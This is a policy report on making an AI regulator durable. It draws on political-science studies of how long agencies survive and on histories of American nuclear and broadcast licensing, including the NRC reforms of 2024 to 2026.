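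Terry Moe is more pessimistic in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). He argues that the winning side knows its opponents may soon run the agency, so it binds the agency with detailed instructions and keeps politicians at a distance. The opponents usually have enough votes to demand a say in the design, which they use to weaken the agency. When Congress created a workplace-safety regulator in 1970, it gave rule-writing to the Labor Department, research to an institute in another department and appeals to an independent commission. Moe concludes that American agencies are often ineffective because of how politics shaped their design. An AI bill would need at least four Republican senators, who could ask for similar concessions.

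The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that insulating an agency from later politicians also makes it harder for the agency's founders to correct it if its officials stray from its mandate. Congress's power to insulate agency heads from the president also has legal limits, which were at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Laws with defenders

Procedures help only if somebody uses them, so a law also needs defenders, as Social Security has in its beneficiaries. Levinson and Sachs point out that lawmakers can also protect their policies by weakening their opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans curtailed collective bargaining for most public employees, whose unions had largely supported Democrats, and so weakened the people most likely to reverse Republican policies.

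The Affordable Care Act, the health-insurance law of 2010, gives a clearer test than Social Security, because a president and majorities in both houses wanted to repeal it. In July 2017 Senate Republicans brought a bill under a budget procedure exempt from the filibuster, so they needed only a simple majority. Millions of people had gained coverage under the act, and the bill failed 49 to 51, with three Republicans voting against it. In December, Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, again by simple majority. The penalty visibly burdened some people, while its benefits were spread thinly over everyone else.

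An AI safety regulator looks more like the penalty than the coverage. Its main benefit would be preventing accidents, and few voters would know they had gained. Auditors, insurers and firms that had already paid to comply might defend it, but they would defend the parts that brought them business, which might not be the parts that kept people safe. Treaty partners might also defend it.

### The democratic objection

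In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and worked out from mortality tables that every law should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that the approach of each expiry would set off violent struggles over property. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes the same tension: stable law lets people plan but frustrates democratic majorities. Jefferson's objection is particularly strong for AI, because voters in ten years will almost certainly know more about it than today's legislators.

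Supporters of entrenchment can answer that a later repeal may not reflect what most voters want. If a concentrated industry can get its way on technical questions that few people follow, a barrier to repeal protects the majority. This answer works only where the public still supports the rule. Once most people reject a rule, its passage by an earlier majority doesn't make it legitimate. Entrenchment may not even preserve such a rule. According to *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, when voters' preferences keep moving in one direction, entrenched law ends up as unstable as ordinary law and less popular.

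The objection also applies to functional methods of entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs find no fully persuasive reason to condemn an unrepealable statute while accepting a policy designed to have the same effect, and voters are less likely to notice such a policy. The objection is much weaker if legislators entrench only the regulator's access to information and its authority to act, and leave the rules themselves open to revision. Later majorities would then still decide how strict to be, with better evidence than they would otherwise have. But leaving the rules open to revision would also let an industry seek weaker ones.

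## Statistical studies of how long agencies and laws last

Political scientists have measured how often American agencies close and whether insulating them from politicians helps them last. Herbert Kaufman made an early count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 agencies he listed inside the main federal departments in 1923, 148 (about 85%) were still there in 1973.

Comparing two lists misses agencies that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. Kaufman also left out bodies outside the departments, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission. To avoid these gaps, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to trace agencies created between 1946 and 1997, omitting advisory bodies and a few other types. Of the 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had closed by the end of 1997, although the article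 gives the share as 62%.

Kaufman's and Lewis's findings may differ partly because they count closures differently. Lewis counts an agency as closed if it loses its name, its place in government and its function together, even if its staff and some of its work carry on elsewhere. This includes the four narcotics agencies that the government closed when it set up the Drug Enforcement Administration, although federal drug enforcement was getting stronger. The government closes agencies far more often than it gives up their powers.

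### Reading a hazard rate

Most of these studies estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose 100 agencies open together. If 10 close in the first year, the hazard rate is 10%. If 9 close in the second year, it is still 10%, because only 90 were left. If 9 more close in the third year, it rises to 11%, though the number of closures hasn't changed.

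If each agency had a 2% chance of being terminated each year, about 36 of the 100 agencies would remain after 50 years. At 5%, about 8 would remain. Kaufman's figures imply a rate of roughly 0.3% a year. For comparison, *The mortality of companies*, which covers more than 25,000 listed North American firms from 1950 to 2009, reports that about half disappear within a decade regardless of age, or about 7% a year.

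Agencies still open when a study ends need special treatment, since nobody knows how long they will last. In a study ending in 1997, an agency created in 1990 and still open counts as seven years without a closure.

### Elections and closures

Lewis found that an agency's risk of closing at any given time was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than tripled when control of both had passed completely from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, while Kaufman had found no difference.

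However, the data end in 1997 and cover a period when presidents mostly left it to Congress to abolish agencies created by statute. In 2025 the Trump administration shut down the US Agency for International Development, which a 1998 law had established as an independent body, and moved its remaining work to the State Department. Congress had passed no law abolishing the agency. The administration also cut the Department of Education's staff by about half, although the statute creating the department stayed in force. Being created by statute may therefore protect an agency less today than Lewis's estimate implies.

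### Whether insulated agencies last longer

Insulating an agency may achieve little if a new majority can rewrite the law. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested this with a statistical model of how long 423 of the post-war agencies would last. The model estimates that an agency exempt from normal review by the White House budget office had close to a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, against 20% for other agencies. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had an estimated 35% chance of lasting that long, against 25% for those without fixed terms. Agencies that had to include appointees from both parties were more than twice as likely as others to last 50 years.

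Regulators also tended to last longer whatever their structure, with a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25% for agencies with other functions. But a multi-member commission without protections such as fixed terms was only about a third as likely to last that long as an agency with a single head. Proposals for an AI commission therefore need to specify such protections as well as the number of seats.

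The result for fixed terms is weaker than it looks, because it passes only a lenient statistical test and a fixed term isn't the same as removal protection. Fixed terms also don't guarantee independence. Lewis cites work by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms.

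The budget result has several problems as a guide to AI regulation. Only 39 agencies had the exemption, and most were government corporations, such as Amtrak, or bodies serving Congress or the courts. The exemption also differs from independent funding, because Congress may still appropriate the agency's money every year. Some agencies gained the exemption only after their creation, but Lewis could not tell which. Agencies that survived longer had more time to gain it, which may explain part of the result.

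The exempt agencies include the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Election Commission. Both survived the whole period and so count as successes for insulation, even though the first had its staff cut and the second later had vacancies.

### The selection problem

Congress chooses which agencies to protect, and it may choose the ones it values most, which might have lasted anyway. A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose 100 agencies have strong supporters and a 60% chance of survival, while another 100 have weak supporters and a 20% chance. Congress protects 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, and the protection has no effect. On average, 52 of the 100 protected agencies would survive, compared with 28 of the 100 unprotected ones, so a simple comparison would wrongly credit protection with raising the survival rate by 24 percentage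 points.

| | Insulated agencies | Survivors | Other agencies | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supporters | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Weak supporters | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Insulated agencies survive 52% of the time and other agencies 28%, so a useless protection seems to raise the survival rate by 24 percentage points. That is more than twice the difference Lewis found for fixed terms.

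Lewis knew of the problem and controlled for each agency's function, the year it was created and whether opposing parties shared power at the time. The results held up under these controls, but there was no good measure of an agency's support among the groups it served, which is the factor that produces the false result in the example.

Lewis also theorizes that insulation works because Congress's preferences change more slowly than the presidency's. On this theory, an agency that presidents can't easily redirect stays close to what Congress wants, so Congress leaves it alone. Lewis assumes this closeness because no measure of policy exists across so many agencies. If the theory is right, insulation protects an agency while Congress is content with its policies, but protects it much less if an industry changes Congress's mind.

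### How the risk changes with age

In 1967 the economist Anthony Downs argued that government bureaus become less likely to close as they age, because they build up supporters. Theories of insulated design imply that an agency should instead become more vulnerable with age, as the coalition that founded it breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested both predictions on 398 of the post-war agencies, 57% of which had closed.

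Their own model starts from the fact that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare and visible failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians do better to wait for more evidence, much as in Pindyck's pollution example. The model therefore predicts that the risk of closure starts low, rises as failures come to light, and falls once the worst agencies have gone. The data broadly fit that pattern and contradict both older theories. The timing of the peak is less certain. A simple graph puts it at about five years, a more flexible model can't distinguish year two from year five as the peak, and the article's conclusion puts it at year twelve.

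On these averages, an AI regulator created in 2027 would be most at risk sometime between 2029 and 2039, after at least one presidential election and probably while the AI industry was still growing.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large, which they explain by the upfront cost of shutting an agency down. But a government short of money can also keep an agency open and cut its funding severely. The study wouldn't detect this because it leaves out agencies that exist formally but no longer function. Carpenter and Lewis defend the omission by arguing that such cases are rare and often end in formal closure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is a counterexample, and the omission is serious for anyone who wants to keep a regulator strict.

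### Programmes, amendments and repeals

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was at greater risk when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said they estimated a 4 to 5% risk each year that a programme would end or change substantially during its first ten years. At that rate, between 34% and 40% of programmes would do so within a decade. Because the figure combines endings with changes, it can't be compared directly with the closure rates for agencies.

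Amendments are harder to interpret than closures because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Congress amended the Clean Air Act of 1970 heavily in 1990, for example, and added a programme against acid rain. Counting amendments would make that law look unstable, even though it gained force. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studies why Congress soon amends some major laws and leaves others as they were. It traces the difference partly to whether opposing parties shared power when the law passed and how far the House and Senate disagreed at the time. Both conditions could apply to an AI law passed by the new Democratic Congress and signed by President Trump.

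The direction of change is clearer for repeals. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) examined major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012, identifying them from sources such as old newspapers and reference books. They found that the strength of the majority party explains repeals better than gradual shifts to the left or right among members. In a summary of the research, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) report that repeals jump when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did after the 1994 elections.

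*Congress in Reverse*, their later book, opens with the puzzle of why Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017. They had held more than fifty symbolic votes against the act in six years, but a few defections in the Senate defeated the real attempt, which fits the emphasis on party unity. The method relies on newspaper reports, which cover the repeal of a famous law but may miss a technical exemption that does as much damage.

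In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik uses case studies instead of statistics, which lets him examine interest groups directly. He argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the old alliance of interests and leads firms to invest on the assumption that it will stay. Airline deregulation did both after 1978, as carriers rebuilt their networks and new competitors appeared. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the old lobbies in place, and Congress gradually restored special tax breaks.

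Patashnik also counted the acid-rain programme's market in pollution permits as a success, because power companies had built their plans around it. But a federal court threw out a related regulation in 2008, and new rules made the permits largely redundant. By 2012 their price had fallen almost to zero, although the statute creating the market was still in force. Members of Congress defended the market because firms had invested in it, but that support could not protect it from a court ruling.

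### Evidence from Britain

A British government with a parliamentary majority faces fewer obstacles than an American president. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) point out that if American patterns held in systems like Britain's, agencies there should be short-lived, because two cohesive parties alternate in power and little prevents a new majority from abolishing them.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, which carry out government services at some distance from ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that drew heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them. Financial autonomy gave some protection. These agencies mostly delivered services, so the findings may not apply to regulators, but they suggest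 that good performance might not protect an AI regulator from closure.

By contrast, O'Leary (2015) found that political turnover made no significant difference to which public bodies the British government listed for abolition or merger in its mass review of 2010, while a body's age and type did. Advisory bodies were five times more likely to be listed than other types. A single review is a poor test of turnover, however, because every body in it faced the same new government.

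### Industry pressure

None of the large-sample studies measures how hard an industry pushed against its regulator. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to include interest-group support, but their data cover more than 6,000 agency-years, and each might have needed its own measurement.

Without such a measure, we can't tell whether regulators live long because they resist their industries or because the industries have come to find them useful. The risk of closure eventually falls as agencies age, but this is weak evidence against Callander's race, which implies that the threat to a regulator grows along with its industry. Most agencies in the sample don't oversee a fast-growing industry, and a powerful industry may prefer a weak regulator to none.

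*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts* (2012) comes closer by comparing four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, all closed. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to the active network of groups around it. With one survivor among four very different agencies, the comparison can't separate the network's effect from the effects of the endowment's other distinctive features. The endowment also gives its supporters grants, while a regulator mostly imposes costs on the firms around it.

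## Nuclear power: a regulator created before its industry

The history of a single industry can show the pressure that the large-sample studies leave out. Civilian nuclear power is the clearest American case of early regulatory authority, because Congress created the regulator eight years before it let private companies own reactors.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body. There was no industry to object when the act also gave the federal government a near-monopoly over reactors and fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the present regulator, Walker and Wellock (2010) recount that the act ruled out private commercial use and mentioned peaceful uses only in passing.

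Congress changed course with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private firms build and run reactors, with a licence required for each. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors, although the United States had no urgent need for the electricity. The Act made the AEC responsible for encouraging those firms and for protecting the public from radiation, while the agency continued to make weapons. For reactors classed as research and development, which included the early power plants, Congress told the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that its duties required.

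### Promotion inside the regulator

The nuclear industry of the 1950s was too weak to pressure its regulator. Utilities doubted that reactors would make money, so the AEC offered them research in its own laboratories and free use of nuclear fuel for seven years. By August 1955 only five companies or groups had announced plans to build. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, thought this was too slow, and in 1956 they narrowly failed to pass a bill requiring the AEC to build six plants itself.

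The pressure to go easy on safety therefore came from a government that wanted an industry to exist. AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would stop nuclear power from developing. In Callander's race, officials lose power as firms grow, but the AEC had full legal power and faced hardly any firms, and it was still reluctant to use that power.

The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. It could first grant a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run safely at the site, even if some technical questions were still unanswered. Once the company had built the plant, the AEC had to find that the plant would adequately protect the public before issuing an operating licence. This let the agency decide when it knew more, which is the right approach under Pindyck's theory of waiting, but the company spent most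 of its money between the two decisions.

The first contested case tested this weakness. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissile material than it consumes, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it had too little information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the commission had ruled on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he intended to be at the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. They had refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

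Three labour unions challenged the permit, and a federal appeals court set it aside. The Supreme Court restored it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the AEC could wait until the second step to make a definite finding on safety. The unions feared that the AEC would not refuse a licence to a finished plant. Brennan answered that the company was building at its own risk, and that even the government accepted that the AEC could not consider the investment. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once "millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that goes unused.

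The AEC did license the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though little radioactivity escaped. Neither the license nor the accident proves that the investment swayed the AEC, which might have approved the plant anyway.

A later case supports Douglas more directly. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost its owner more than $5 billion, and federal regulators eventually gave it a full operating licence. It never went into commercial service, because New York State refused to take part in evacuation planning and then agreed with the owner to close it. The state had no part in the earlier approvals and found it easier to say no. A regulator that first examined an AI model after a company had spent billions of dollars training it would be in much the same position as the AEC.

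### The liability cap

Even enthusiastic companies wouldn't run reactors without insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but too little to cover a serious accident. In 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government stepped in. That year the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government coverage and limited the industry's liability to the combined sum. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could estimate the damage from a bad accident.

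Anderson was also angry about the Detroit permit and used the bill to change the licensing process. The act established the expert committee in statute, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. Congress thus obtained stricter procedures when the industry needed something from it. A legislature could make a similar bargain with AI companies that want protection from lawsuits or faster permits for data centres.

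A serious drawback of capping liability, however, is that it gives owners and insurers less reason to worry about the worst accidents, so preventing them depends more on the regulator. The scheme has also lasted much longer than the ten years for which Congress first granted the government cover. Congress has kept renewing it, with a much higher limit, and in 2024 extended it until 2065.

### Growth without enough inspectors

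The industry eventually grew quickly, and then something closer to Callander's race began. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a whole plant, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar offers. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs produced 800 megawatts or more, although the industry had only run plants of 200 megawatts or less.

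From 1965 to 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Staff per case therefore fell by almost 80%, even though no one had cut the budget. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

If a reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt, and in a large plant the molten fuel might break through the containment building. Safety in large plants therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which the AEC had barely tested. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to develop fast breeder reactors.

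In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran a preliminary experiment with an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the coolant escape through a break and then injected emergency water, about 90% of which flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The result showed that the AEC's methods of predicting how real cooling systems would behave were unreliable. The systems themselves might still work, since the model differed greatly from a real reactor, whose core was 12 feet long.

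The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were short of power and wanted faster licences, and the agency was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971 it issued interim rules on emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The rules did require some plants to run at lower power. But the test results became public, and the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

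The AEC weakened its own safety work in two of the ways listed earlier, by shifting money and by reading its duties narrowly, and neither required a new law. Walker and Wellock, who as official historians of the agency's successor may have reason to present it favorably, point out that its staff also imposed many requirements over the industry's protests. In June 1971, for example, the AEC proposed cutting the radioactive releases it allowed from plants by a factor of about 100.

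### Calvert Cliffs and the break-up of the AEC

For years the AEC maintained that it could regulate only radiation, and not, for instance, the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers. The courts agreed. When members of Congress offered it that authority, the AEC opposed their bills unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. The National Environmental Policy Act, which was not specific to reactors, then forced the AEC to study the other environmental effects of its decisions.

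The AEC complied with the act as little as it could. Under its new rules, the boards that heard licence cases would ignore environmental effects unless somebody raised them, and would accept other agencies' certificates instead of weighing the effects themselves. In cases announced before March 1971, 14 months after the act took effect, the boards would consider only radiation. Owners who already had construction permits could keep building without an environmental review until they applied to operate their plants.

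Opponents of a nuclear plant on the Chesapeake Bay sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC had argued that the country urgently needed the electricity, but the court held that delay and expense did not excuse an agency from duties that Congress had set. James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman that summer, chose not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles.

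McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described this kind of procedure, in which legislators give outsiders information and the right to sue. It worked against an agency that didn't want to be bound. But judges can weaken it again. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer much more to agencies in cases under the same act.

Critics had long wanted separate agencies to promote and to regulate nuclear power. The Joint Committee's staff had considered the idea after the Detroit dispute but advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 finally moved the government to act. Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could, among other things, license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its research and promotional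 work to a body that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

The AEC would probably be recorded as a failure in a count of closed agencies, but its licensing powers survived and passed to a body with a clearer purpose. The same conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it could arise for AI, because all three of the main bills now before Congress would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

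The new commission no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it still missed important dangers. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators misread the problem and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment held. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, and nobody had compiled the reports of similar malfunctions at other plants. After the accident the commission suspended new operating licences until 1980, tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. It then licensed more than 40 reactors to run at full power over the next nine years.

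### Whether strict licensing stopped new construction

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978. Many supporters of nuclear power blame the regulator, and if they are right, a durable licensing power did great harm. Utilities that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal and gas, and air pollution from coal kills many people. People tend to blame a licensing agency for an accident, but seldom for the pollution from plants used instead of reactors.

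In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and they fell in some places and periods. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The comparison suggests that American conditions contributed to the increase there, but regulation is only one possible cause. Countries also differed in how far they standardised designs and in how utilities raised money. The study doesn't assign any share of the increase to regulation.

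*Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an article by a co-author of the study for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, puts more weight on Three Mile Island. After the accident, delays grew and costs soared at plants under construction, which made up about a third of the American fleet. New safety rules, high interest rates and lawsuits all contributed, but the article does not estimate the share of each.

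The timing also complicates the case against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Lang (2017) found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. The AEC, which had a duty to promote the industry, was still in charge when the rise began, so its break-up can't have started it. Lang calculated that nuclear power might now cost about a tenth as much if the early trend had continued to 2015. That projection combines the effects of every cause of the reversal. It also starts in a period when General Electric and Westinghouse were selling plants at a loss, so the early prices understate what reactors cost.

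In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively, including misleading figures for early demonstration reactors, and using "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if the plant were built in one night. Interest adds a lot to the cost when construction is slow. If a company spends $4 billion in equal yearly amounts and pays 8% interest, the total is about $4.7 billion if the work takes five years and $6.3 billion if it takes 12, but the overnight cost is $4 billion in both cases.

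Koomey and colleagues use this criticism to argue that the study understates how expensive nuclear power is. But where a regulator caused the delay, overnight costs also leave out part of the cost of regulation.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traces more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than to the reactor's hardware. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, since inspections and design changes take up supervisors' and engineers' time, so the direct effect of safety rules probably understates the total effect of regulation. These studies support the view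 that regulation raised costs considerably, but they don't establish a single percentage for the increase or show that licensing alone ended construction.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The complaint about cost has influenced the law more than the uncertainty about whether it is correct. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024 with support from both parties, required the commission to license reactors efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. It also gave the commission new powers to hire staff and pay them more. The amendment counts as weakening regulation only if one thinks the old standard was right, and the new wording left plenty of room for strict rules.

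President Trump went much further in May 2025 with the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order criticised the commission for having authorised, since 1978, only two reactors that went into commercial operation. That figure doesn't show whether the commission refused applications or received few, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors. The order made "facilitating nuclear power" part of the commission's mission, partly restoring the 1954 mandate without a vote in Congress. It called for staff cuts and a complete revision of the rules by November 23, 2026. The commission would have to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and could charge applicants only up to a fixed cap, so it would lose money on slow reviews.

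In a letter the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the spending committees, counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one of them, which is 553 pages long. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported another proposal in September, covering both licensing and oversight.

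Murray and Kaptur were most concerned about radiation. Existing rules require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". They are based on the assumption, shared by most radiation-protection bodies, that even small doses carry some risk. In his order, the president called the science behind this assumption unsound. In July the commission proposed replacing the requirement with fixed thresholds and letting some workers average their doses over several years. The two legislators said they supported efficiency but asked whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of so many changes.

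In October the commission finalised another change, a rule that lets companies support an application with results from reactors tested by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. The president had wanted it to examine only new risks in such designs, which would have meant relying on a department descended from the part of the AEC that promoted nuclear power. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reprints the commission's announcement, applicants must still meet all its requirements and explain how their plant differs from the one tested. The commission therefore kept more room for its own judgement than the president's order had suggested.

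A second October rule, also reported by Newsroom America, is meant to settle most contested licence hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November the commission narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted the Detroit reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on designs and issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", a phrase taken from the president's order. The committee's chairman welcomed the change. Senator Anderson had written the panel into law in 1957, so the president could not abolish it, but he could have its work cut to the minimum the law requires.

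The commission also had about 500 fewer staff in June 2026 than in July 2024, according to *Nuclear Power* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Most of the loss came from voluntary retirements, and the period began ten months before the order, so the order can't account for all of it. By July 2026 the commission had used the ADVANCE Act's new powers only to pay $335,000 in bonuses to 18 employees. It expects many more applications while it has fewer staff, a position similar to the AEC's in the late 1960s.

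The independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has narrowed too. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without stating a cause. Another order from that year subjects the rules of independent agencies to White House review, and the NRC listed it among the orders governing its October rule on tested designs. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy. In *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026), he also argued that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster.

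No one has yet shown that these changes have made reactors less safe, and several of the largest were still proposals in September. The ban on building or running a reactor without a licence has been in place since 1954. The changes affect what an applicant must prove, who checks it and how long they may take. The president has pursued most of them by changing personnel and reinterpreting existing law, neither of which needed a new statute.

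AI has contributed to this pressure. The order lists AI first among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply, although it also cites rivalry with other countries and recent blackouts in Spain and Portugal. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 and now plans to restart. Even if AI companies don't lobby the nuclear regulator, their demand for electricity gives the government its own reason to want faster approvals, as its fear of falling behind the Soviet Union did in 1954.

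## Broadcasting: a licensing power that stayed while its standard eroded

American broadcasters have needed a federal licence since regular broadcasting began in 1920, and since 1927 the law has allowed officials to grant one only if the station will serve the public interest. By the end of the century, renewal was almost automatic, although Congress had never repealed that test. In 2026 the government used its licensing power against a television network whose programmes the president disliked.

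### A licence that officials could not refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress wrote it with ships and telegraph companies in mind. According to *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1973), the country had about 576 broadcasting stations by early 1923. Their signals often interfered with one another.

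Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, refused a new licence to a New York telegraph company because he couldn't find a wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), a federal appeals court held that he could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference but could not turn an applicant away. The judges cited a 1912 congressional report that compared radio licences to the registration of merchant ships.

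He then tried to control stations through the terms of their licences. The Zenith Radio Corporation could broadcast only from 10 p.m. to midnight on Thursdays, and only when a General Electric station in Denver didn't want the time. The government prosecuted Zenith for broadcasting at other hours and on another wavelength. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), the judge ruled for Zenith because the act gave the Secretary no power to impose such restrictions. Hoover stopped assigning wavelengths, and almost 200 new stations went on the air in about seven months.

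The 1912 act was early, but it gave officials almost no standing power, so two court rulings left them helpless when the technology changed. The industry's growth then made a stronger law easier to pass, the opposite of what happens in Callander's race. Established stations were losing listeners to interference and wanted it stopped. Their trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters, had already endorsed a test based on the needs of the public.

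### The bargain of 1927

The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission and let it refuse a licence unless the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase the act did not define. A broadcasting licence could last at most three years, and applicants had to give up any claim to own their frequency. The act also forbade the commission to censor programmes, so officials had to judge a station's service without dictating what it said. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these terms and passed the licensing power to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

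The new commission used its power quickly. In 1928 it told 164 of the more than 600 stations to show that they served the public interest, and over 60 of those 164 closed. It later refused to renew two stations' licences because of what they had broadcast. One was KFKB in Kansas, where John Brinkley, who claimed to restore men's virility with goat glands, prescribed medicines to listeners he had never examined. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal in 1931, reasoning that a station's past conduct was good evidence of its future service.

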